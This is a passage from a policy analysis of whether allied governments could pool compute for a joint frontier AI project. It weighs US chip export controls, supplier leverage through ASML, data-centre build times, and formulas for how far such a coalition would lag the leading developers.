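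Airbus came closest to facing the kind of outside offer that could break up an AI coalition. In 1978 Boeing invited British Aerospace to build the wings for its new 757. British Aerospace joined Airbus the following January, but British Airways ordered the 757 with Rolls-Royce engines, so Britain benefited from both sides. A follower might likewise want to pay into a joint AI project and still buy American models. The coalition would be much easier to hold together if Washington allowed that.

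## Could the leader's country stop it?

The US government could act against a joint developer without winning over the coalition's members one at a time, because it can order American companies to stop supplying the developer. The developer would depend on those companies for most of its chips, much of its rented computing and its first AI coding agents.

| What the project needs | How Washington could interrupt it | Likely speed | What the project would still have |
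|---|---|---|---|
| New chips from Nvidia or AMD | Require an export licence and refuse it | Days | Chips already delivered |
| Foreign chips made with American technology | Extend the same licence requirement to them | Days to weeks | Chips already delivered |
| Computing rented from American companies | Restrict how they use their chips, or ban them from serving the project | Days to weeks | Data centres the coalition owns |
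| AI coding agents | Order developers to suspend access | Hours | Open-weight models |

### Export licences for chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence for exports that affect national security or foreign policy. Nvidia and AMD can generally ship AI chips to the EU, Canada and Australia without one. Commerce could stop a joint project simply by requiring licences for those shipments and then refusing or not answering the applications.

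The leader's country can restrict exports by writing privately to a company. In late August 2022, the US Commerce Department sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports, about six weeks before it published the general rules, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Public rules can also take effect quickly. Commerce filed its latest chip rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, with public comments to follow, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

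A public project run by allied governments could hardly get around American chip controls by buying from smugglers, even though the controls leak. Quartz (2026) reports that chips got through one gap in the rules for about a year, and that a source in the supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands.

The November rule targets China and adds no general licence requirement for the EU, Canada or Australia. It does add one for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because Chinese companies might use data centres there. A public data centre in Singapore, one of the countries in Lagodinsky's proposed consortium, now needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American company's data centre there generally doesn't.

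Pooling could also bring European sites under the rule. Chips now need a licence if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and Commerce adds together sites that share work as a unified whole. If a coalition linked its machines in this way, one member's Chinese customer could trigger a licence requirement for new chips at every site.

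The US government has considered going much further. In March, Commerce officials drafted a rule that would have required American permission for almost all AI chip exports, although it could still have changed or been dropped (Bloomberg Government, *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales*, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, projects with more than 1,000 chips, far fewer than the 3 million Leicht's project would need, would probably have required prior approval from the US government and would have had to disclose sensitive commercial information.

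### Cloud services and coding agents

The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, according to a Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). The November rule controls their services indirectly, by restricting what data centres may do with American chips. The president can also use emergency economic powers to forbid American companies from serving a particular foreign organisation. Sanctions against an allied government's project would be extraordinary, but they could take effect on the day of the order.

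A data centre in Frankfurt is therefore not secure if an American company operates it. The coalition could protect its main training sites by owning the buildings and chips and employing the operators. Leicht's $25 billion of temporary computing would be harder to protect, because the companies with the most chips to rent, such as SpaceX, are mostly American.

A new laboratory would also need American AI agents to write and test much of its code until it had a good model of its own. The June suspension showed how quickly Washington could cut off access to these agents. Washington doesn't always need a formal ban to limit access. Axios reports that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of government concerns.

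The law is less clear on models than on chips. The November rule abolished a special export category for model weights, the parameters of a trained model. But the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the government never published the June directive. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether abolishing the category makes a similar order harder to issue.

AI companies can refuse to supply agents to the project even without a government order. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. He suggests buying agents from a competitor such as OpenAI, or offering to run American agents on the project's own chips. If that failed, researchers could use open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. Since these are only about four months behind the frontier on general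 capabilities, losing American agents would slow the project but probably not stop it.

### What the letters of intent guarantee

The European Commission has tried to secure chips for its gigafactories by signing letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, describes their purpose as ensuring "seamless access to necessary hardware". DW describes them more cautiously, as letters of intent to provide chips to groups involved in the projects.

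A letter of intent normally records a plan and does not oblige the company to deliver. The letters are evidence that the three companies want the business, and could help European bidders compete with American cloud companies for scarce chips. But a chipmaker can't promise that the US government will allow the export. Even a firm order would probably not protect the buyer, because such contracts usually excuse the supplier when its government bans the export.

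Washington's own commitment to export AI chips to the EU is weak. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said it would "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place.

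CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* points out that the US-EU statement sets no deadline for the purchases and doesn't specify who will buy the chips or how many. It also leaves Washington free to approve exports site by site. Days after the two sides published it, President Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes and regulations he disliked. A dispute unrelated to a joint AI project could therefore affect Europe's access to chips.

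### Could the project use other chips?

Few companies outside the United States and China make AI chips for data centres, and those that do make very few. South Korea's FuriosaAI designed its RNGD chip to run trained models. The chip performs about a quarter as many operations per second as an H100 at the precision developers commonly use for training. The first mass-produced batch, in January 2026, had 4,000 cards, equal to roughly 1,000 H100s, while Leicht's project needs the equivalent of 7.5 million.

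European designers are further behind. EuroHPC is helping fund a data centre chip from the Dutch company Axelera, but it is also meant for running models. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, according to the Council of the EU. Intel cancelled two planned factories in Magdeburg, Germany, in July 2025. *EU seeks to boost Europe’s chip demand in tech sovereignty bid* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission now wants to increase demand for European chips by combining orders. That could help over time, but the gigafactory tender does not require sites to switch to European processors.

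Even a successful European or Korean design would probably not escape American law. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can require an American licence if it is powerful enough and its makers used American software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip plant uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. The November rule keeps this power in force worldwide. Plants must also presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer has approved or authorised status or the plant can show otherwise.

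Huawei is the largest supplier outside American control. Its Ascend 910C has about 80% of an H100's computing power, and Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company planned to make around 600,000 of them in 2026. Those chips would have the computing power of about 480,000 H100s, but Chinese companies would want most of them. The Commerce Department has warned that even using Ascend chips may break American export law. A coalition that wants independence from the United States would also gain little by depending on China, and the gigafactories may buy hardware only from Europe or "likeminded countries".

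### The coercion shield

If the coalition can't replace American chips, it could try to deter Washington from cutting off the supply. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped chip sales to the project, the members would withhold supplies that American AI companies need, particularly lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Chip plants build chips in layers. For each layer, they coat a silicon disc with a light-sensitive material called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, and etch or fill the exposed areas. Shorter wavelengths of light can produce finer patterns. ASML's older machines use 193-nanometre light, while its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light.

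To make this light, a laser hits about 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second and turns them into glowing plasma. Air and glass would absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it sold 44 in 2024 for about €8.3 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's main AI chips, depends on these machines.

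Other countries control parts of the chip supply chain. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Japanese companies dominate the supply of EUV photoresist and of the machines that apply it.

Leicht thinks the threat could work because the coalition would ask very little of Washington, which would only have to let Nvidia keep selling to the project. The threat is also aimed at Nvidia, which would have a strong reason to lobby for the project because it would lose supplies it needs to stay in business if the coalition carried it out. Leicht still calls it a highly risky bet, because followers would use up some of their best bargaining power on protecting the project instead of negotiating access to American models.

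There is some precedent for this. In October 2025 China announced broad new limits on rare-earth exports. The following month it suspended them, and Washington suspended one of its own new export-control rules for a year. But China is a single government that doesn't rely on American military protection, and many manufacturers had only small stocks of the rare-earth magnets they needed.

### How soon would it hurt?

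Withholding EUV machines, the most famous chokepoint, is one of the slowest to take effect. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 of these machines and expects another 20 next year. If ASML withholds the new ones, the chipmaker can keep making as many chips as before. It loses a sixth of its planned output, and only once the new machines would have been installed and ready for production.

| What the suppliers withhold | Who controls it | When chip output would begin to suffer (rough estimates) |
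|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Netherlands, with German parts | After a year or more |
| EUV spare parts and maintenance | Netherlands | Within weeks or months |
| Photoresist | Japan | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within weeks or months |

The project would suffer sooner. Leicht's plan requires an average of 62,500 Blackwell chips a month, equal to about 156,000 H100s. If deliveries stopped for a month, the project would miss out on more computing power than the seven follower clusters have altogether.

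Withholding maintenance would pressure Nvidia much faster than withholding new machines. But most of the damage would fall on TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which has no part in the dispute, and those plants also make the chips the coalition wants. The members could limit the cutoff to plants in the United States, such as Intel's and TSMC's in Arizona, which would spare Taiwan but hurt Nvidia much less.

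### Do American parts give Washington a veto?

The coalition could still threaten to withhold ASML's machines, even though they contain American parts. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes key parts of the light source, and Washington has long used its influence over the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China. Washington can therefore block a sale, but American law can't force a Dutch company to deliver machines from Dutch factories.

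Washington could retaliate by cutting off the supply of the light source. ASML would soon be unable to finish machines for anyone, including any plants the coalition hoped to build. This would also hurt American chip companies, so Washington would be unlikely to do it first. Leicht hopes for "uneasy mutual access" because neither side can make advanced chips without the other.

### Would the suppliers' governments take part?

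Apart from withholding EUV maintenance, the fastest ways to hurt Nvidia are controlled by Japan and South Korea. Leicht doubts that either country would reliably join, and withholding supplies would go against the purpose of Pax Silica, to which both belong. If only the EU, Canada and Australia took part, the shield would consist mainly of ASML and its European suppliers.

The Dutch government decides on export licences for ASML's machines, but it has not signed the joint purchasing agreement for gigafactories. Its experience with the chipmaker Nexperia could also make it cautious. After the government intervened in the Chinese-owned company in September 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers warned of shortages. The government suspended its intervention order seven weeks after issuing it.

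The EU could act without Dutch support. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, allows it to restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on a member state, and no single government has a veto. But the Commission can take about four months to examine a case, and national governments normally have another eight weeks to decide whether it counts as coercion. By then, Washington could have stopped several months of chip deliveries. To deter Washington, members would have to agree on their response and announce it before the project began.

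Retaliation could cost the participants more than the project. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra 10% tariff on those goods would come to €53 billion a year if trade didn't fall, although American buyers would pay part of that. The EU's share of Leicht's budget is around $104 billion a year.

Military pressure would be more frightening. In March 2025 Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. That year, the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated that replacing American conventional forces in Europe would cost around $1 trillion over 25 years, twice Leicht's budget. Washington could use this dependence without withdrawing its forces, because doubt about whether they would stay might lead the Baltic states or Poland to oppose the shield.

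### Would Nvidia protect the project?

Nvidia might object to a chip ban even if nobody threatened the company. If 60% of Leicht's budget for chips and data centres went to Nvidia, the company would receive $41–45 billion a year, about a fifth of its revenue in the year to January 2026. A coalition would also be a particularly useful customer because it would have no alternative to Nvidia, whereas Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and may buy fewer from Nvidia in future.

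But Nvidia would lose much less than $41 billion if it could sell the same chips to someone else. In a shortage, American customers would probably take most of them. The company would have more reason to defend the project if demand from other buyers weakened.

Nvidia's influence in Washington is also less certain than when Leicht wrote in June. In January 2026 the Commerce Department ended its general policy of refusing licences for certain AI chips for China and began to judge applications case by case. Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after a scandal. According to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, the November rule was the first policy response to the scandal.

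Huang's departure may not be permanent. Combs (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that Trump said a campaign for Huang's return "isn't a bad idea". Even so, Nvidia's supporters might have to persuade several parts of the government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule.

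### A rival that Washington doesn't take seriously

Washington might also let the project buy chips because it expects the project to fail. Leicht thinks that many Americans would dismiss a European-led attempt and that chips are harder to portray as dangerous than a model that can find software flaws. On this view, officials would see little reason to risk a conflict with Nvidia and US allies.

This protection would weaken as the project improved. A good first model would be evidence that the chips mattered, and intelligence agencies might then press for a ban. The coalition would therefore want as many chips as possible before it produced such a model. If Washington waited until halfway through Leicht's four-year plan to impose a ban, and deliveries had been steady, the project would already have 1.5 million Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 3.75 million H100s. That is more than twice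 what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Washington could threaten the owners over how they used those chips, since the November rule also covers some changes in use after export. But it could not easily remove the chips from data centres that allied governments owned and guarded. The coalition could protect itself further by ordering more chips in the first year, though it would then have fewer of the newer, faster ones.

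## Could a coalition act fast enough?

A coalition that hurried could train a large model about a year and a half after its governments agreed to the project. At a more typical European pace, it would need more than three years. Leading developers have recently multiplied their compute by about four each year. At that rate, a joint cluster that opened in two years and matched the leader's compute today would be only a sixteenth as large as the leader's by then. Followers can make up part of that difference by learning from the leader, but some of the ways they do this are starting to disappear.

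### From agreement to a trained model

Some steps have to follow one another, since nobody can run chips in a building without power. Others can overlap.

| Step | Likely time | What can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement, law and funding | 2–24 months | Choosing sites and approaching researchers |
| Permits and power | Months at a prepared site, years where the grid needs new lines | Legal work and design |
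| Construction up to 1 gigawatt | 1–3.6 years | Training in the first finished buildings |
| Chip installation | Weeks to 6 months after purchase | Construction of other buildings |
| Recruitment | A few months for a core team, 1–2 years for 3,000 people (rough estimates) | Every other step |
| Main training run and testing | 4–6 months (rough estimate) | Construction of later buildings |

Governments can find large sums quickly. In 2025 the EU adopted SAFE, a €150 billion defence loan programme, ten weeks after the Commission proposed it, using a procedure that gives the European Parliament no vote. Decisions that need every country's approval take longer. EU leaders agreed on their pandemic recovery fund in July 2020, and the last countries ratified the borrowing behind it ten months later. The gigafactories have been slower than either, with builders due to be chosen about two years after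 the Commission's announcement.

A smaller project is also behind schedule. France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Center for Future Generations. The initiative appears to be the non-profit laboratory that still had no settled funding, location or leadership in February.

Getting power to a data centre can take longer than constructing the building. 404 Media points out that power plants and transmission lines take years, while a warehouse full of chips is easy to build. Some developers avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Abilene data centre in Texas was designed to start on natural gas and connect to the grid later. Leicht suggests looking for places with spare capacity, such as Scandinavia, France,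 Finland and former industrial areas of Germany. He notes that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

The best evidence on construction times comes from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction starts. The one-year figure was xAI's forecast for Colossus 2, which the company probably missed. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in February 2026, but in April it had about 560,000 H100-equivalents, well under half of the 1,475,000 that Epoch AI now lists there.

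xAI's first data centre went up faster. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's report, repeats the company's claim that it finished Colossus in 122 days after hearing that the job would take 24 months. But xAI started with an empty factory, and the first version had about 100,000 chips. A coalition could copy the idea by looking for disused factories with strong grid connections.

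Europe may soon have a site of comparable size. The data centre at Sines, in Portugal, had no AI computing power in October 2024 and 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. Epoch AI expects it to have 470,000 by the end of September 2027, almost 80% of the minimum for all seven gigafactories combined. Microsoft will use the site, so construction in Europe was evidently not the main obstacle in this case.

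Announced dates are often too early, though. SynMax, a company that sells data on construction projects, says nearly 600 data centre projects totalling more than 30 gigawatts were supposed to open in 2026. It now expects around 200 to open, totalling around 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes some of the problems at OpenAI's sites, including difficulty getting equipment and financing and a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio.

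Getting and installing chips need not add much time if the coalition orders them before the buildings are ready. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install its hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. A new customer might wait longer for delivery because American companies have already placed very large orders.

Adding up the steps that can't overlap gives three rough totals:

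- **Fast:** 2 months for agreement, 12 for construction and 4 for training and testing, or 18 months.
- **Middle:** 10 months, 24 months and 5 months, or three and a quarter years.
- **Slow:** 24 months, 43 months and 6 months, or about six years.

The fast case needs an emergency procedure, a site that already has power, and faster construction than even xAI probably managed. The middle case assumes that every member country approves the plan before building starts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the middle case assumes a building time near the upper end of that range.

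### Leicht's two years and the gigafactories

Leicht expects the project to produce a rudimentary model within months of its first clusters opening. If things go well, he thinks it could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. Under his plan, the project would save time by renting chips and taking over public supercomputers, so researchers could start work on the first day.

xAI is the closest precedent. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, and 19 months later it released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of the time on many benchmarks. But xAI had one person in charge and needed no agreement between governments. Grok 3's computing hardware also cost about $3 billion, while New Carlisle has cost roughly $35 billion. Two years is therefore possible but optimistic, and the negotiations before launch would come on top.

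The gigafactories are on a much slower schedule. Abecassis and colleagues expected five by 2027, but the Commission now wants them running by the middle of 2028, about 40 months after the announcement (Stan, 2026, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*). A large site needs only 40,000 H100-equivalents to open. Epoch AI forecasts that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have about 3.7 million by the start of 2028, more than 90 times as many. A developer that rented a whole first-phase gigafactory and repeated Grok 4's training run would finish around the middle of 2029, four years after Grok 4 came out.

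### How to measure a moving target

Suppose a coalition orders a cluster equal to all the compute the leader has today, and opens it *t* years later. If the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the coalition's share of the leader's compute on opening day is

r = 1 / gᵗ

With g = 2.5 and t = 2, r is 1/6.25, or 16%.

The coalition's model would be closer to the leader's than you would expect from the 16% figure, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* × *a*.

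A coalition that knows the latest methods is behind only in physical compute, by a factor of 1/r. The leader's effective compute was that much lower

L = ln(1/r) / ln(g × a)

years ago. With a = 3, L is 0.91 years, or about 11 months. On opening day, the coalition could train a model about as good as one the leader could have trained 11 months earlier.

This lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes it from the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, which is harder to predict. If the coalition bought no more chips after opening day, it would get closer to that level only through better algorithms. Reaching it would take ln(1/r) / ln(a) years, or 20 months, and the leader would have advanced further by then.

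### What growth rates fit the end of 2026?

The value g = 2.5 matches an older trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Since August 2024, the largest single site has doubled every seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. In November, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Compute grows faster than spending because chips get cheaper for the same performance, so 4 is a reasonable value of g for a leading developer.

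Estimates of *a* differ much more, although *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, compares three that agree fairly well. An older Epoch AI estimate works out to 2.8 a year, Anthropic's chief executive guessed 4, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found about 3. The last estimate, however, is for the cost of running models, based on the fall in open-weight model prices after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

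Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The range is wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can track progress on them for long.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is the rate that matters most to followers. Its weighted average is a reduction of about 60-fold per year, and its median is 16-fold. The author chose the weights subjectively, so the median is the safer estimate.

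A coalition might also have out-of-date methods. If its algorithms are *d* years old, the lag becomes

L = (t × ln g + d × ln a) / ln(g × a)

The table shows the result for a cluster that opens after two years.

| g | a | Share of leader's compute | Lag with current methods | With methods 6 months old | With methods a year old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 16% | 11 months | 14 months | 17 months |
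| 4 | 2 | 6% | 16 months | 18 months | 20 months |
| 4 | 3 | 6% | 13 months | 16 months | 19 months |
| 4 | 10 | 6% | 9 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 4 | 50 | 6% | 6 months | 11 months | 15 months |

Fast algorithmic progress helps a coalition if it keeps up with the latest methods, but otherwise puts it further behind. Using six-month-old methods adds over four months to the coalition's lag if *a*, the rate of algorithmic progress, is 50, and two months if *a* is 2.

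Delay also increases the number of chips a coalition would need. With g = 4 and a = 10, a coalition that wanted to trail by no more than six months would need about 2.5 times the leader's present compute if its cluster opened in two years, and about 10 times the leader's present compute if it opened in three. A one-year delay in agreeing on a site would therefore quadruple the size of the cluster required.

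### Reasons the real lag could be different

The formula compares total compute, but the leader has to serve customers and a new coalition doesn't. If the leader uses half its compute for customers and the coalition uses all of its own for research and training, the coalition's share doubles and its lag falls by about two months.

The leader's growth could also slow. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will also slow because larger projects require new data centres and chip factories, which take longer to build. If g fell to 2 and *a* stayed at 10, the lag for a two-year project would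 be less than six months.

Financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leaders, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). OpenAI has internally forecast that its data centres will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, about twice the power that Leicht's project would use at full size, four years after it began.

Some algorithmic improvements favour whoever has more compute. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements work the same way, a follower with a small cluster gains less from them than the leader does, and the formula underestimates the follower's lag.

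The experience of open-weight developers is a rough test of the formula. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With r = 0.1, g = 4 and a = 10, the formula gives a lag of seven and a half months, but Epoch AI measures an average lag of four months between the best closed and open-weight models since January 2026. Even with a = 60, the formula would give five months, which is still longer than the measured lag.

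Followers therefore seem to do better than the formula predicts. Some open-weight developers probably have more compute than Z.ai, and some may train their models to score well on benchmarks. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies haven't released. But part of the difference is probably real, most likely because followers learn from the leaders' models as well as from their methods.

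### Do AI models speed up the leaders' research?

A coalition's lag will grow if the leaders use AI to improve their algorithms faster than others can copy them. Evidence published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suggests a real but moderate effect so far.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Success on separate tasks doesn't translate directly into faster research, since people still have to check the results and decide what to try next.

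The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If all 3,150 people in Leicht's plan did the same, they would use about $2.6 billion worth in 18 months. Leicht's $3 billion budget for foreign coding agents would cover that, but not much growth in use.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier test of judgement, in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026.

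In its August risk report, Anthropic more cautiously described AI as making research significantly faster overall but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A company can hand a quarter of its work to AI without doubling its speed if experiments still have to wait for chips.

In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in AI progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually good score to more compute and organisational investment. Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors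 was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The index is better evidence than an interview remark, although it could miss a recent change.

Even a moderate speed-up would lengthen the coalition's lag. Suppose AI makes the leader's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast, while the coalition's methods keep improving at the old rate of a = 10. With g = 4, the lag after two years grows from 9 months to almost 13. The coalition could avoid some of this by using its own agents, but the leader would have better agents and far more chips to run them on.

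The advantage may have limits. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an argument by Phil Trammell that even millions of automated researchers could hinder one another, because someone has to divide the work and combine the results. That might give followers enough time to copy the most important results.

### How followers catch up

Hiring is the quickest way to learn unpublished methods. Leicht calls it "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because researchers take what they know to their next employer. Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruitment because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of these people already work for American companies, and citations do not reliably show who can run a very large training project.

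Leicht thinks this route could close soon. Companies increasingly divide their secrets between teams, so each person who leaves knows less. If AI agents do more of the research, employees will also have less reason to exchange information. If a coalition spent two years on a treaty before hiring anyone, its recruits could have much less to teach it.

Published work helps followers even when the leader leaves out important details. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and others work out how. However, leaders can also copy followers, especially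 those that publish their models.

Training also takes time. If a run lasts three months, a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still finish three months later, and the leader would have kept working in the meantime.

Open-weight models let followers skip much of this. A coalition that started from the best one available would be about four months behind the leader on its first day, and could spend its compute on improving the model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Those are different measures, so the gap in cyber capabilities may not have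 closed as quickly.

However, the developers of open-weight models may stop releasing new ones. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models, and Meta has changed its plans more than once. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing models once they become dangerous enough. Licences can also exclude military uses.

The most effective method may be distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's comparisons suggest that it can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar performance severalfold. For example, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, although distillation was only one of the techniques used.

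Distillation needs surprisingly little text. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting may have contained 100 billion. But small distilled models lose much of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while distilled models scored 49.1% with 7 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. To get the best reasoning, a developer still needs reinforcement learning and the compute for it.

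If distillation were worth a factor of three in compute, it would cut the nine-month lag in the table to about five and a half months. But followers can lose access to the leader's best model, as they did for a few weeks in June. They could lose it permanently if the leader keeps the model for internal use. Epoch AI concludes that all these methods together probably narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it.

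### When would pooling arrive in time?

At present growth rates, a coalition is very unlikely to match the leader's compute on the day its cluster opens. The cluster would need 16 times the leader's present compute if the project took two years, and 64 times if it took three. Followers would have a much better chance if the leaders slowed down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A slowdown that applied only to the most capable developers would give a coalition extra time, which it could not get by spending more.

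A model some months behind is a more realistic aim. If OpenAI's compute grows fourfold in 2026, it will have about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, and 112 million two years later if the trend continues. That second figure is probably too high, for the reasons Epoch AI gives. Halfway through its four years, Leicht's project would have 3.75 million. Assuming that OpenAI uses half its compute for customers and a = 10, the lag would be:

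| What the project can use | Lag behind OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Current methods and distillation worth a factor of three | 5 months |
| Current methods without distillation | 9 months |
| Methods a year old, without distillation | 16 months |

None of these results beats the four-month lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A coalition should therefore start from the best open-weight model unless it has a strong security reason not to. It should expect its own training to be most valuable if new open-weight models stop appearing.

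To get near the top of the table, the members would have to hire a core team and rent chips within a few months, while lawyers were still setting up the permanent organisation. They would also need at least one large site that already had permits and power. Buying into a project under construction, as Microsoft has done at Sines through a cloud company, would be faster than designing a new campus.

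Coalition members would then have to keep spending. A coalition five months behind the leader would fall further behind unless its effective compute grew as fast as the leader's, and Leicht expects a model to remain useful as a frontier model for about three months. If a treaty paid for only one cluster, the coalition would produce one good model, and then each delay in ordering the next cluster would add almost its full length to the lag.

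## What would a joint project change, and would it make AI safer?

A coalition that hired quickly and bought enough chips might trail the leader by five to nine months. Whether that would be close enough depends on what its members mean by "checking" the leader. Another strong developer could also push its competitors to take more risks.

### Four meanings of a check

| What members want | What would provide it | Largest useful lag (rough estimates) |
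|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to good models | Chips they control and a model nobody can withdraw | About a year for most office, hospital and government work |
| Bargaining power over price and terms | A substitute they would accept, or something else the leader needs | Several months |
| An end to monopoly | A competing supplier outside American jurisdiction | A few months |
| Ability to resist coercion | Equal capability in areas such as hacking and defence, and a secure supply of chips | Weeks, or none |

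Guaranteed access is the easiest to achieve. A coalition with its own data centres could download the best open-weight model today and nobody could take it back, but it would be worse than the leader's model. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office published advice from more than 100 experts, who considered models behind the frontier an "imperfect substitute" for the best ones (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026). They wanted Europe to remove barriers to building frontier models at home and to secure access to foreign ones.

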